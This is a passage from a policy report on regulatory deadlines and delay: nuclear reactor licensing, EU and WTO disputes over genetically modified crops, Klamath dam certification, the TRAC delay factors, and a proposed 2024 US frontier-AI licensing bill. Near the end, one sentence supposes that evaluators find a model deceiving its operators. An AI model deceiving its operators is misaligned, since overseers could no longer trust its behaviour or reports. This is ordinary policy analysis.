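The events of 2026 also count against the simple version of the theory. KSL reports that Makary and Prasad resigned under pressure after controversies over vaccines and treatments for rare diseases. In the disputes with Moderna and uniQure, they had held products back, which should have been the safe choice according to the theory. But shareholders, analysts and trade reporters were following every letter from the agency to both companies, and uniQure also had patients who knew exactly which treatment they were waiting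 for. Officials probably have much less to fear from delaying a product that few people have heard of.

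## Nuclear reactor licensing in the United States

A drug company usually has a finished product by the time the FDA judges it. In the 1970s, by contrast, American electricity companies were building nuclear plants while regulators were still working out what a safe plant needed, so a new requirement could mean tearing out finished work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor licensing in 1975, later adopted rules to limit such changes. It is still drafting fixed deadlines for its own decisions.

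### Requirements that changed during construction

At that time, a company needed a construction permit, which was based on a preliminary design, and an operating licence, which it applied for once it had built most of the plant. The second review could come years after the first, and it took into account whatever the NRC had learned in between.

The Shoreham plant on Long Island is an extreme case. In the mid-1960s, the Long Island Lighting Company expected to have it running by 1973 for about $75 million. The company finished construction around 1984 at a cost of roughly $5.5 billion, more than 70 times the estimate. Consumer prices had about tripled by then and the company had enlarged the plant by half, but together those changes explain only about a fivefold increase.

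The NRC was responsible for some of the rest. Tests in the 1970s showed that steam rushing into the pool of water below the reactor could strain the containment more than its designers had allowed for, and owners of this type of plant had to strengthen it. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC also required a workable emergency plan for the surrounding area before it would grant an operating licence. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that it could not evacuate people safely and refused to take part, so the finished plant ran only low-power tests. The NRC later relaxed the rule and granted a full licence in 1989, after the company had agreed with the state to close the plant. But New York's utility regulator attributed about $1.4 billion of the cost to the company's mismanagement.

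The Three Mile Island accident showed why the NRC couldn't freeze its requirements, though Shoreham's owner had reason to complain about the changes. In March 1979 a relief valve at the Pennsylvania plant stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators believed it had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The NRC responded with many new requirements for control rooms, instruments, training and emergency planning. Half-built plants had similar control rooms, so exempting them from the new requirements would have meant finishing them with a known fault.

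Rule changes explain only part of the rise in costs across the industry. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that "soft" costs, such as the supervision of labour, made up more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Safety regulation accounted for only part of the longer rise in the cost of containment buildings. However, soft costs are hard to separate from the effects of rule changes. A crew that waits for a revised drawing still needs supervisors, and an accountant would record their pay as a labour cost even if the NRC had caused the revision.

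### The backfit test, step by step

Backfitting is the NRC's word for imposing a new requirement on a plant that already has its permit or licence. In its guidelines, the NRC calls this an inherent part of regulation but says it should happen only after a formal review. The rule that governs it is section 50.109 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which eCFR's *Backfitting* reproduces. It works in four steps:

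1. The NRC determines whether the change is a backfit. It is one if a new or different rule, or a new staff interpretation of an old rule, would alter the plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation. For modern plants, the protection begins when the NRC issues the construction permit.
2. It checks for an exception. The cost test does not apply if the plant needs the change to comply with its licence, existing rules or its owner's written commitments, if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or if the NRC is redefining what counts as adequate.
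3. If no exception applies, the NRC must show that the change would bring a substantial increase in overall protection.
4. It must also show that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at that plant.

Suppose the NRC's staff want another emergency pump at a half-built plant. If the owner promised one in writing, the owner must install it. If the plant would not be adequately safe without the pump, the NRC must order the change regardless of cost, though it may consider cost when choosing among adequate solutions. If the plant would be adequately safe without the pump, the NRC must show that adding it would substantially improve safety and that the improvement justifies the cost. The NRC could not require a pump on this last basis if it hardly reduced the risk, even if the pump were cheap.

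The rule requires the NRC to consider the cost of construction delay as well as the price of the equipment. It also bars the NRC from withholding any licensing action while the agency prepares a backfit analysis, so officials can't hold up a licence merely because they are considering another requirement.

The rule's weak point is that it does not define adequate protection. The NRC could avoid the cost test by saying that the old level of protection had never been adequate. It has to document its reasons, but in an emergency it may do so after acting, and its own executive director is responsible for carrying out the rule. The exception is still hard to do without. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it could have let the NRC weigh cost against measures needed for basic safety, and the NRC rewrote it the next year. After the 2011 Fukushima accident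 in Japan, the NRC used the exception to order American plants to prepare for the loss of all power, without having to show that the benefits exceeded the cost.

The backfit rule would be harder to apply to AI. Nuclear engineers can estimate how much adding a pump would reduce the chance of an accident by combining the failure rates of valves, pumps and power supplies. The estimates are uncertain, but they give the regulator and the plant's owner specific figures to dispute. An AI evaluator can name a defect and publish its reasons, as a justified change of test requires, but it has no comparable way to calculate how much a new safeguard would reduce the chance of a disaster.

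### Settling the design before construction

The backfit rule gives little protection to a company still waiting for its first permit. It also does not stop opponents and officials from raising questions at the second review, when the plant already exists. In 1989 the NRC added another route, Part 52 of the same title, to settle those questions earlier.

Part 52 offers a combined licence, which the NRC defines as permission to build a plant at a specific site and, under certain conditions, to operate it. A company can rely on a site the NRC has already approved and a reactor design it has already certified. Separate provisions limit the NRC's power to reopen those matters, a protection it calls "issue finality". Before loading fuel, the company must show that it has met the acceptance criteria written into the licence. It knows these criteria from the start, although a problem found during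 construction can still delay the plant's opening.

The arrangement binds the company as well as the regulator. Vogtle 3 and 4, in Georgia, were the first reactors to enter operation under combined licences, in 2023 and 2024. Their owners needed NRC approval to depart from Tier 1, the most protected part of the certified design. The NRC now suggests that some of the changes they requested "may not have been important to safety", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Vogtle still opened about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate. Stable requirements couldn't prevent its builders from starting with incomplete drawings or its main contractor, Westinghouse, from going bankrupt.

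In July 2026 the NRC proposed *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would set thresholds the NRC must meet before ordering changes and give companies more flexibility over changes they want. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) explains that the NRC could no longer alter a certified design just to make plants more alike. This limit seems reasonable, since a company partway through construction would have to pay for a change that would mainly benefit later plants.

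### The denial of Oklo's application

On 11 March 2020, the start-up Oklo applied for a combined licence to build a small reactor called Aurora in Idaho. The NRC accepted the application that June, although it knew that information was missing. World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application* (2022) calls this a novel two-step approach, in which Oklo would fill the gaps before the detailed review began.

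Oklo's application never got past the first step of the NRC's review. The NRC sent questions in September, and Oklo answered in October. The NRC then sent three rounds of questions about the worst accident the reactor could plausibly suffer, according to Energy Central (2022). Oklo filed new reports in July 2021 and supplemented them that October, but the staff concluded that information was still missing. In its letter to the company, the NRC said that Oklo had "repeatedly failed" to supply the information it needed about the accident analysis and about which equipment mattered for safety.

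The NRC denied Oklo's application on 6 January 2022, almost 22 months after receiving it. GAIN's *NRC Denies Oklo Combined License Application* (2022), a notice from a US programme that helps nuclear developers, notes that the regulator made no finding on whether the reactor was safe. The denial was "without prejudice", so Oklo could reapply with the missing information. The company also had until 10 February to demand a hearing, according to the NRC's Federal Register notice (2022).

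The NRC's denial was probably better for Oklo than another year of questions. Oklo had a dated decision with reasons, and could either contest them or prepare a better application. The NRC could have kept sending questions indefinitely without appearing to refuse.

But the denial came late. The FDA has 60 days to refuse an application it considers too incomplete to review, whereas the NRC spent 19 months after acceptance trying to get a complete application from Oklo. The NRC had accepted the application early to help an unusual company with an unusual design. A deadline for the first step would have preserved that help and forced an earlier decision.

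### Eighteen months

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025 told the NRC to set fixed deadlines, including at most 18 months for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor (*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Federal Register, 2025). The law firm Pillsbury's *NRC Proposed Rule Seeks to Streamline and Accelerate Adjudicatory Proceedings* (2026) contrasts this with a 25-month limit in the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law intended to speed up the agency.

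The order's clock starts at "the first required step in the regulatory process" and should stop only for "applicant failure". The time allowed must also be long enough for a reasonably diligent applicant to succeed. It matters who decides what counts as failure, because staff who ask an unnecessary question and then find the answer inadequate could blame the applicant for the delay. In August 2026 the NRC issued internal instructions with examples of what may count, which give the staff some guidance.

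The NRC bills applicants by the hour, and in his order Trump accuses it of drawing out reviews to collect more fees. The penalty for missing the deadline is therefore a cap on those fees, and the agency bears the cost of any work beyond it. The application is not automatically approved, and the order gives companies no right to sue, just as Executive Order 14409 gives AI developers none.

The limit is also less firm in practice than in the order. The NRC's current 18-month schedule starts only after it accepts an application, and it ends with the staff's final safety evaluation instead of the Commission's decision. The NRC allows 18 months each for construction permits and operating licences, so a company using the older two-step route could face 36 months of review without the NRC missing either target.

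The order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. In March, officials said they were on schedule, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). On 1 December, the NRC's website still left fixed deadlines for final decisions to "a future rulemaking".

A final rule of 3 November sets new time limits for public hearings by sorting disputed applications into three tracks, each with completion dates (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The NRC dropped a proposed restriction on representation by non-lawyers that would have made it harder for local groups to take part. But the tracks do not cover disputes over denied applications, so a company in Oklo's position would not benefit from the completion dates.

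### TerraPower and Clinch River

In March 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave TerraPower a construction permit for a sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The review took 18 months instead of the planned 27, according to Tan's *Feds greenlight TerraPower nuclear construction in southwest Wyoming* (2026). In September, the NRC gave the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, a construction permit for a small water-cooled reactor at Clinch River. The NRC said it had finished that review in 14 months, four months early, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026).

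The two figures are not directly comparable, because TerraPower's 18 months end with the staff's safety evaluation, while Clinch River's 14 months run to the permit.

| | TerraPower | Clinch River |
|---|---|---|
| Application filed | March 2024 | May 2025 |
| Formal review begins | May 2024 | July 2025 |
| Safety evaluation complete | December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Permit | March 2026 | September 2026 |
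| Start of review to safety evaluation | about 18 months | about 11 months |
| Start of review to permit | about 22 months | about 14 months |
| Application to permit | about 24 months | about 16 months |

TerraPower's review was therefore fast by the NRC's estimate, but it would have missed the order's 18-month limit if the limit had run from the day of filing. Clinch River's review would have met the limit whether or not it ran from filing.

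The order explains only part of TerraPower's speed, because the review was already a year old when Trump signed the order. Tan cites a New York Times explanation that attributes the speed to the 2024 law. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* adds that the NRC used a core team of reviewers and extensive audits. It also reports that in 2024, before the order, the NRC finished the safety review of two small test reactors nearly four months early. Clinch River was an easier case because the site already had its own permit and the reactor's design builds on an earlier one by the same manufacturer.

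The published durations also leave out the considerable work that companies did before the official review began. TerraPower's chief executive, Chris Levesque, called the company's 14,000-page application the culmination of years of talks with the NRC. Such talks are probably a good use of time, since Oklo's experience shows what can happen when a company and its regulator have not agreed on the basics.

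Both permits cover construction only. The Commission said that its TerraPower decision "does not constitute approval of the design", and the company will need a separate operating licence. The backfit rule protects TerraPower from the day of the permit, but it protects less than it would under a combined licence because the NRC has settled fewer issues.

### Whether a fast regulator can stay independent

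Critics doubt that the NRC can meet such limits and still refuse a bad design. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the nuclear industry, objected to the pace of TerraPower's review and questioned the safety of the reactor's sodium coolant, which burns in air and reacts violently with water. The NRC answers that the coolant is at low pressure, so an accident would have less force to spread radioactive material.

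The order also pushes the NRC toward approving reactors. Under it, the agency must weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power and cut its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, to the legal minimum. In November 2026 the NRC narrowed the committee's role, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). When Trump signed the order, the White House said it would not remove any of the five commissioners, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Three weeks later Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson. The current chairman, Ho Nieh, has promised that the NRC "will not be an impediment to nuclear innovation", according to SweetwaterNOW's *Signing Day for TerraPower Permit Marked as Historic Day for Nuclear Energy*.

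Staff losses make the deadlines riskier. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. A rushed reviewer can ask fewer questions or rely more on the applicant's analysis, and neither would show up in the statistics. The study of drugs approved just before a deadline raised the same concern.

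The NRC replies that it has kept its safety requirements and still reviews each application independently. When critics objected to a rule letting developers reuse test data from the Energy and Defense departments, the NRC added a section confirming that applicants must meet the same standards as before. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the nuclear operator Constellation, says the old system wasted time on "silly questions, not the important ones". If he is right, the NRC could drop many questions without making reactors less safe.

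A deadline also does not force the NRC to approve an application, because the agency can meet it by denying an incomplete one, as the FDA can with a complete response letter. The NRC's decisions on weak applications will therefore be a better test of its independence than its speed on strong ones. TerraPower and the Tennessee Valley Authority had prepared for years, so their quick approval is weak evidence of how the agency would handle an application as incomplete as Oklo's.

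No safety record exists yet to settle the argument. TerraPower expects to finish building in February 2031, and the NRC must then decide whether the plant may operate. If the first review missed something, NRC staff would have to raise it after the company had built the reactor, as they did at Shoreham.

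## Repeated postponement before courts and tribunals

A reactor company cannot sue under Executive Order 14300 if the NRC takes longer than 18 months to decide on its application. Other laws allow challenges to delays, and judges have applied them to authorities that postponed decisions for years. Two of the longest disputes concerned genetically modified crops in the European Union and hydropower dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California.

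### A moratorium that nobody adopted

Nobody may sell or grow a genetically modified crop in the EU without approval. If national authorities object to an application, the European Commission proposes a decision and the national governments vote on it. From October 1998 until 2003, the EU approved no applications. Several governments had said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules, including on labelling and tracing ingredients. In May 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

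The European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO, denied that a moratorium existed, but a WTO panel found that one had been in place from June 1999 to August 2003, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case history by the US trade representative's office. According to InforMEA, a portal on environmental treaties, no institution had formally adopted the moratorium, but five governments, the Commission or both had prevented approvals by acting or failing to act. The panel could infer a policy because the moratorium covered every pending application. An AI developer that suspects a similar policy would have only a few other applications to point to.

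The complaint rested on a WTO agreement about food safety and animal and plant health, which requires governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay". No earlier WTO case had interpreted the phrase. WTO's *European Communities* (2006) interpreted it as forbidding any unjustifiable loss of time, so the reason for a delay matters more than its length. An authority may take as long as it reasonably needs to find out whether a product meets its requirements, but even a short delay breaks the rule if it has no justification.

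The panel rejected two general justifications. One was that the existing law was inadequate and a better one was coming. Governments may improve their laws, but in the meantime they must keep deciding applications under the current law. Otherwise an authority could suspend any review by announcing a reform.

The other argument for delay was that the science was still developing and called for caution. The panel thought an authority could be cautious and still finish its review. An authority with doubts can refuse a product, approve it with conditions or, if the evidence is insufficient, restrict it provisionally. The applicant's government can challenge any of these decisions. The panel accepted, however, that a general halt might be justified for a time, for example if new evidence cast doubt on all the products.

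The European side also cited the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms that generally allows 270 days for a decision, and longer if the authority needs more information. The panel declined to rely on it, partly because the United States had not joined. The test for undue delay could still be met, and the panel found such delay for 24 of the 27 products it examined individually.

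The panel treated the moratorium as a choice about procedure, so it did not ask whether science supported keeping the crops out. *Prior Approval Systems and the Substance*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, objects that the moratorium amounted to a ban on marketing. That is a fair description for a company that could not sell its seed for four years. But the panel's approach also meant that the complainants only had to show that the European authorities had no good reason for failing to decide, not that the crops were safe.

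The panel itself was supposed to take six months, but it changed its estimated completion date five times and published its reports 37 months after it was set up. It had to consult scientific experts, and the parties jointly asked for more time. These reasons would probably satisfy the panel's own test, although USTR's history gives no reason for two of the five changes.

The ruling did not bring quick approvals. The panel made no recommendation about the moratorium because the EU had approved a product in the meantime, according to the *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* published by the Oakland Institute, a campaign group. The EU got 12 months to comply on the individual products. It then agreed on extensions with each complainant, including six with Canada that moved the deadline from November 2007 to March 2009. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate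 with trade restrictions, but a month later it agreed to suspend the arbitration. USTR still lists the dispute as pending. The seed companies had no say because only governments can bring WTO cases.

### The application for maize 1507

EU law gives a company its own remedy against postponement. Pioneer, an American seed company, applied in Spain in July 2001 for permission to market 1507, an insect-resistant maize, for cultivation. The EU then replaced the governing directive, so Pioneer had to revise its pending application in 2002. *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber)* (2013) describes what happened next.

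| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2003 | Spain finds no scientific evidence of a risk |
| January 2005 | European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) finds no evidence of likely harm |
| November 2006 | EFSA confirms its opinion |
| May 2007 | Pioneer sues the Commission |
| October 2008 | EFSA confirms its opinion again |
| February 2009 | Governments vote, with no qualified majority for or against |
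| April 2010 | Pioneer sues again |
| September 2013 | Court rules against the Commission |

Pioneer sued under what is now Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which covers failures to act. A company must first formally call on an EU institution to act. If the institution does not define its position within two months, the company has two more months to sue. The court asks whether the institution had a duty to act when it received the call. The court can declare that the institution broke that duty, but it cannot take the decision itself.

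The first lawsuit ended without a ruling. While it was pending, the Commission took the step Pioneer had asked for and put a proposal to the committee of national representatives. The committee's vote was inconclusive, and the rules then required the Commission to send a proposal "without delay" to the Council, where the governments' ministers vote. Ten months later it had not done so, and Pioneer made its second formal call.

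The Commission argued that Pioneer could not sue over a proposal, because a proposal is only a preparatory step. The court replied that this would let the Commission block a final decision indefinitely and leave the applicant without a remedy. The court's reply is relevant to any review with several stages, because an authority can stall the review at a stage that produces no formal decision.

The directive gave the EU 120 days to decide, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant or up to 90 days spent waiting for EFSA. Pioneer argued that this period began in May 2004, in which case it would have ended that December, before EFSA had given its first opinion. The Commission said it began in November 2006, the date of the second opinion. The court did not have to choose, because even the Commission's date put the deadline in March 2007, more than two and a half years before Pioneer's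 second call.

The Commission also said it needed to consider its options after the vote, but it never explained what they were. It feared that the Council would reject the proposal by a simple majority, although the rules required a qualified majority. It said that its members' term was ending, but it had eight months before the transition began. It also did not want to prejudge a coming reform of the rules on growing modified crops. The court called the reform irrelevant to Pioneer's application and noted that the Commission had approved a modified potato on 2 March 2010, one day after its deadline for responding to Pioneer.

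The Commission's scientific argument was better. In June 2010 it asked EFSA to examine new concerns from an independent institute. EFSA's later opinions led the Commission to ask Pioneer for measures to protect butterflies and moths, which Pioneer said its application already contained. The further review was therefore of some use, but the Commission was already in breach when it requested it, and the court held that an authority may not "repeatedly request opinions" while it waits for new data. The court distinguished an earlier case, *Pharos*, in which the Commission had been allowed to seek another opinion on a sensitive question. In that case, no fixed deadline applied, and the Commission had asked for the opinion during the period in dispute.

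The Commission sent the proposal to the Council in November 2013, six weeks after the judgment. According to Agence Europe's *Commission places MON 1507 maize issue before Council* (2013), the Commission intended to authorise the maize if the Council did not act. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed the maize, short of the qualified majority needed to reject it, but the Commission did not authorise it. Governments voted again in 2017, under new rules that let each country ban cultivation on its own territory, and again reached no result. In 2025, EU farmers could still legally grow only one genetically modified crop, an older maize approved in 1998.

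Pioneer therefore won its case and got the next step in the procedure, but never the decision it had applied for. It would have had to make another formal call, and possibly bring a third lawsuit, to force that decision.

Hurrying an approval has risks too. In December 2013 the same court annulled the potato's authorisation because the Commission had broken the procedural rules, according to the EU General Court's press release *The General Court has annulled the Commission's decisions concerning authorisation* (2013). An approval that skips a required step can leave a company worse off than a later approval that a court will uphold.

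### One request, resubmitted every year

Under the US Clean Water Act, a company that wants a federal licence for a hydropower dam must first ask the state to certify that the project meets its water quality requirements. If the state does not act within a reasonable time, which cannot exceed one year, it loses its right to certify the project, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can decide on the licence without the certification.

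PacifiCorp's licence for its dams on the Klamath expired in 2006. The company kept running them on annual interim licences while Oregon and California considered its requests for certification. The dams did not meet modern environmental standards, and modernising them was probably not worth the cost. In 2010 PacifiCorp, the two states and many local groups agreed to work towards removing the lower dams by 2020. They also agreed that PacifiCorp would withdraw and refile its requests whenever necessary to stop the one-year limit from running out. The company did both in a one-page letter each year.

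The arrangement made sense because farmers, fishermen, conservationists and several tribes were negotiating over the river, and detailed conditions would have been of little use for dams that might soon be gone. But the agreement depended on federal money that never came. In 2012 the Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream and which had not signed the agreement, asked FERC to declare that the states had lost their rights. FERC refused, reasoning that each letter was a new request with a new one-year limit.

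The D.C. Circuit overturned FERC's decision in January 2019. Sentelle (2019) wrote for the court in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Fed. Energy Regulatory Comm'n* that the statute limits the time for acting on a request, and that PacifiCorp had never intended to submit a new one. PacifiCorp's file had been complete and ready for review for more than a decade. The states had therefore failed to act, through what Sentelle called "deliberate and contractual idleness". If an annual letter could restart the time limit, the limit would have no effect.

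FERC warned that the ruling could cause further delay, because it would have to deny PacifiCorp a licence and a plan to remove the dams would then need new state certifications. Sentelle answered that practical concerns could not override the statute, and that removal might already have been under way if FERC had applied the limit years earlier. Projects beyond the Klamath were also waiting. Of 43 licence applications then before FERC, 27 were awaiting a state's certification, four of them for more than ten years.

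FERC approved the removal of the four lower dams in 2022, and the last of them came down in 2024. It is unclear how much the ruling contributed, since plans to remove them were already in progress.

The applicant is usually the one complaining in disputes about delay, but here it benefited because it could keep running old dams on old terms. The D.C. Circuit (2025) later noted that a company renewing a licence may want to put off certification to avoid stricter environmental standards. An AI developer could have the same incentive if it were allowed to keep selling an existing model while its licence renewal was under review. The people harmed by the delay would then need a right to challenge it.

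### How later decisions narrowed the ruling

The court had left open whether a truly new request would restart the one-year limit, and how different it would have to be. FERC and other courts focused on who had wanted the extra time. In one Vermont case, FERC concluded that the applicant had withdrawn and refiled its request to get more time to consider its own studies, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC's Clean Water Action Section 401 Waiver Analysis Continues to Evolve* (2021). On that reasoning, the state had not been stalling and kept its rights.

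Courts came to require evidence of a coordinated scheme between the state and the applicant. In an undated article on a case about the Nevada Irrigation District, the law firm Troutman reported that no court had found enough evidence of such a scheme since *Hoopa Valley*. The D.C. Circuit's 2025 opinion describes *Hoopa Valley* as involving an agreement made "solely with the intention of delaying certification".

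Protecting a state is reasonable when the applicant chose to wait, but officials can make waiting the applicant's best choice by saying they will refuse the request unless it is withdrawn. The applicant then files the withdrawal letter itself, and there may be no written agreement. PacifiCorp and the states lost partly because they had put their arrangement in a contract.

### The six TRAC factors

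Most US laws do not say what happens when an agency is late. The Administrative Procedure Act's remedy for unreasonable delay then applies, but only if the law requires the agency to take the action in the first place. In *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), usually called *TRAC*, the D.C. Circuit set out six factors for deciding when a delay is unreasonable:

1. The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason", so there has to be some sensible explanation for it.
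2. If Congress has set a timetable or otherwise indicated how fast it expects the agency to move, that can determine what is reasonable.
3. Delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than when the matter is purely economic.
4. The court should consider what other work, of equal or higher priority, would suffer if it ordered the agency to hurry.
5. It should also consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
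6. The court need not find that the agency acted in bad faith.

The factors have no fixed weights, and a court may respond to even a serious delay with only a mild order. In *TRAC*, the Federal Communications Commission had gone years without deciding whether the telephone company AT&T owed its customers refunds. The court kept jurisdiction over the case and required the agency to propose dates for a decision and report on its progress, but did not order it to decide.

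Two conservation groups won *In re American Rivers and Idaho Rivers United* (2004). They had petitioned the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in 1997 to consult the federal fisheries agency about the effect of hydropower dams on endangered fish in the Snake River basin. More than six years later, FERC had not answered. The D.C. Circuit called the delay "egregious" and gave FERC 45 days to issue a decision that the groups could challenge in court. FERC could still reject the petition, just as the European Commission could still propose refusing maize 1507.

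In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the same court agreed that the FDA had taken longer than the 180 days Congress allowed to decide on Barr's generic drug applications, but refused to order it to hurry. The FDA was late with other companies' applications too, so an order would only have moved Barr ahead of them in the queue and delayed their drugs.

### An AI licence left undecided for a year

Suppose Congress required a licence to release a frontier model and gave an authority 120 days to decide each application, without saying what should happen if it was late. A developer files a complete application on 1 March 2028. The authority asks one question, which pauses the 120-day period for 30 days and makes the decision due on 29 July. After receiving the answer, the authority says only that its review is continuing. On 1 March 2029, with the decision 215 days late, the developer sues.

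The statutory deadline would be the developer's best argument. The authority's silence would also help, because the court would have no explanation to assess. The developer would not have to show that officials disliked the company or wanted to help a rival, which would be very hard to prove if the evaluation was secret.

Health and welfare would count on both sides. The *TRAC* court had in mind people harmed while an agency does nothing, such as workers waiting for a safety rule. A delayed model might help doctors find treatments, but it might also help someone attack a hospital's computers. If the authority could point to a specific dangerous ability it was still testing, a court would be reluctant to order a decision before the test was finished. A general statement that AI is developing quickly should carry much less weight.

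Commercial harm to the developer would also count, and it would be large, since a year is more than seven times as long as a top-rated model typically keeps its lead. But the authority might answer, as the FDA did against Barr, that it had only a few qualified evaluators and that other developers were ahead in the queue. That answer would fail if the authority had meanwhile licensed a competitor that applied later, unless it could explain why the later application was easier.

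On these facts the developer would probably win. Its case would be much weaker without the 120-day limit, because courts often tolerate delays of more than a year where Congress has set no timetable. If the developer won, the court would most likely order the agency to decide by a certain date or to report on its progress, and the agency could still refuse the license.

The *TRAC* test would be of little help to a developer today, because Executive Order 14409 creates no enforceable rights and Congress has exempted export controls from this part of the Administrative Procedure Act.

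### What happens if silence means consent

Even a successful challenge takes a long time.

| Dispute | Complaint | Ruling | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO case on modified crops | May 2003 | September 2006 | 3 years 4 months |
| Maize 1507, second lawsuit | April 2010 | September 2013 | 3 years 5 months |
| Hoopa Valley, from the petition to FERC | May 2012 | January 2019 | 6 years 8 months |

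The court put the Hoopa Valley case on hold for part of that time, and US courts can act much faster when a matter is urgent. Still, a frontier model would probably be obsolete before a court ruled in an ordinary lawsuit. Deemed approval avoids this delay because the applicant automatically receives approval when the deadline passes.

Automatic approval can also let an unsafe product onto the market. The FDA's old 60-day limit was still in force in September 1960, when Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed the application, found the safety data inadequate and repeatedly returned the application as incomplete. Each new submission restarted the 60 days. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. Later that year Congress ended approval by default for new drugs.

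Kelsey used clock resets much as a stalling official would, but she had identified missing evidence that the company had not supplied. A deemed-approval rule with no resets could have put thalidomide on the American market before anyone knew it harmed unborn children.

Deemed approval also applies to the wrong cases, because difficult applications take longer and the unfinished group is therefore likely to contain more than its share of dangerous products. Suppose an authority finishes 90 of 100 applications on time, and one of the remaining ten products is dangerous. If the authority does nothing, all ten are released. If it refuses all ten on the last day, it stops the dangerous one but also holds back nine safe ones. Refusing all ten is better if the dangerous product would do more than nine times as much harm as one safe product would do good. A higher share of dangerous products in the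 unfinished group makes refusal on the last day more attractive to a careful official.

States have also used this approach under the Clean Water Act. California twice refused certification to two irrigation districts "without prejudice", as the NRC did with Oklo. In *Turlock Irrigation District v. FERC* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that such a refusal counts as acting on the request, so the state kept its certification authority and the districts had to apply again. Inf'OGM, a French publication on genetically modified crops, argued that lawsuits like Pioneer's could similarly lead the Commission to propose refusals, because pressure to decide could leave it no time to discuss EFSA's concerns with companies. It suggested this as one possible reason why only Pioneer had sued.

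A protective refusal, like the denial of Oklo's application, at least gives the applicant something to contest or correct. But an authority that refuses the same application every year for lack of time is in effect still postponing it.

The Clean Water Act limits the danger of default approval because a state that misses the deadline loses only its own say. A dam still needs a federal licence, so no project goes ahead solely because an office was slow. An AI law could do the same by requiring two authorities to consent to a release. If one did not respond in time, the other would still have to decide, and it would need enough expertise to notice what the first had missed. This arrangement can still harm the public, because a state that misses the deadline forfeits water quality conditions that would have protected people downstream, who had no control over the delay.

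## Proposed US licences and rules for evaluators

In December 2024, five US senators proposed something close to the hypothetical licence with a 120-day limit. Their *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have let the Commerce Department stop the release of a frontier model after a 90-day review. Congress has not passed that bill or any later one that would make developers submit models for testing. The most detailed bill of 2026 would instead leave the release decision to the developer, license the organisations that check the developer's safety work, and let the government halt a model in an emergency.

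### A 90-day review with no rule for a late decision

The 2024 bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations if they were general-purpose or designed for certain fields, such as biology. A new office in the Commerce Department would have designed a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It would have judged these risks against a person's ability to create such a threat without the model. The developer would have run the test and sent in the results with a notice that it planned to release the model.

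The bill then allowed, but did not require, the under secretary in charge of the office to review the model. A review had to finish within 90 days of the office accepting the notice, but the bill set no time limit for accepting it. The office also could not pause the 90 days while it waited for a developer to answer questions, so a slow developer would have used up the office's review time.

The office of Senator Maggie Hassan, one of the sponsors, said the bill would ensure "a presumption of approval". The text partly supports this, because it banned the release of a model only if the under secretary had prohibited it. A developer that had run the test and given notice could apparently have released its model before the review was finished. However, the Commerce secretary could have issued regulations on timing, which might have required developers to wait.

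The under secretary might still have been able to prohibit a model after missing the deadline. The bill required a prohibition to be announced within five days of finishing the review, but it did not address reviews that finished late. A company that launched its model on day 91 might have had to withdraw it on day 120, which would have been impossible if the company had already published the weights. Under the Clean Water Act, by contrast, a state that misses its deadline loses its authority over the decision.

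If the office prohibited a model, the developer would have received an explanation. It could have asked for a second review, with another 90-day limit, and appealed to the Commerce secretary, who also had 90 days. If a developer used both routes in turn and officials took all the time allowed, the process would have lasted 280 days.

The bill did more to limit changes in the criteria. The office would have had to judge results by standard rubrics, which it would send to Congress, and could not have required tests for risks other than the five listed in the bill. That would have protected a developer from a late demand to measure a model's effect on elections, for example. But evaluators who found that a model deceived its operators could have required tests of this only if it bore on one of the five risks.

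The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called the proposal the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI. The senators introduced it about two weeks before the congressional term ended, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct.

### A compulsory test without a pass mark

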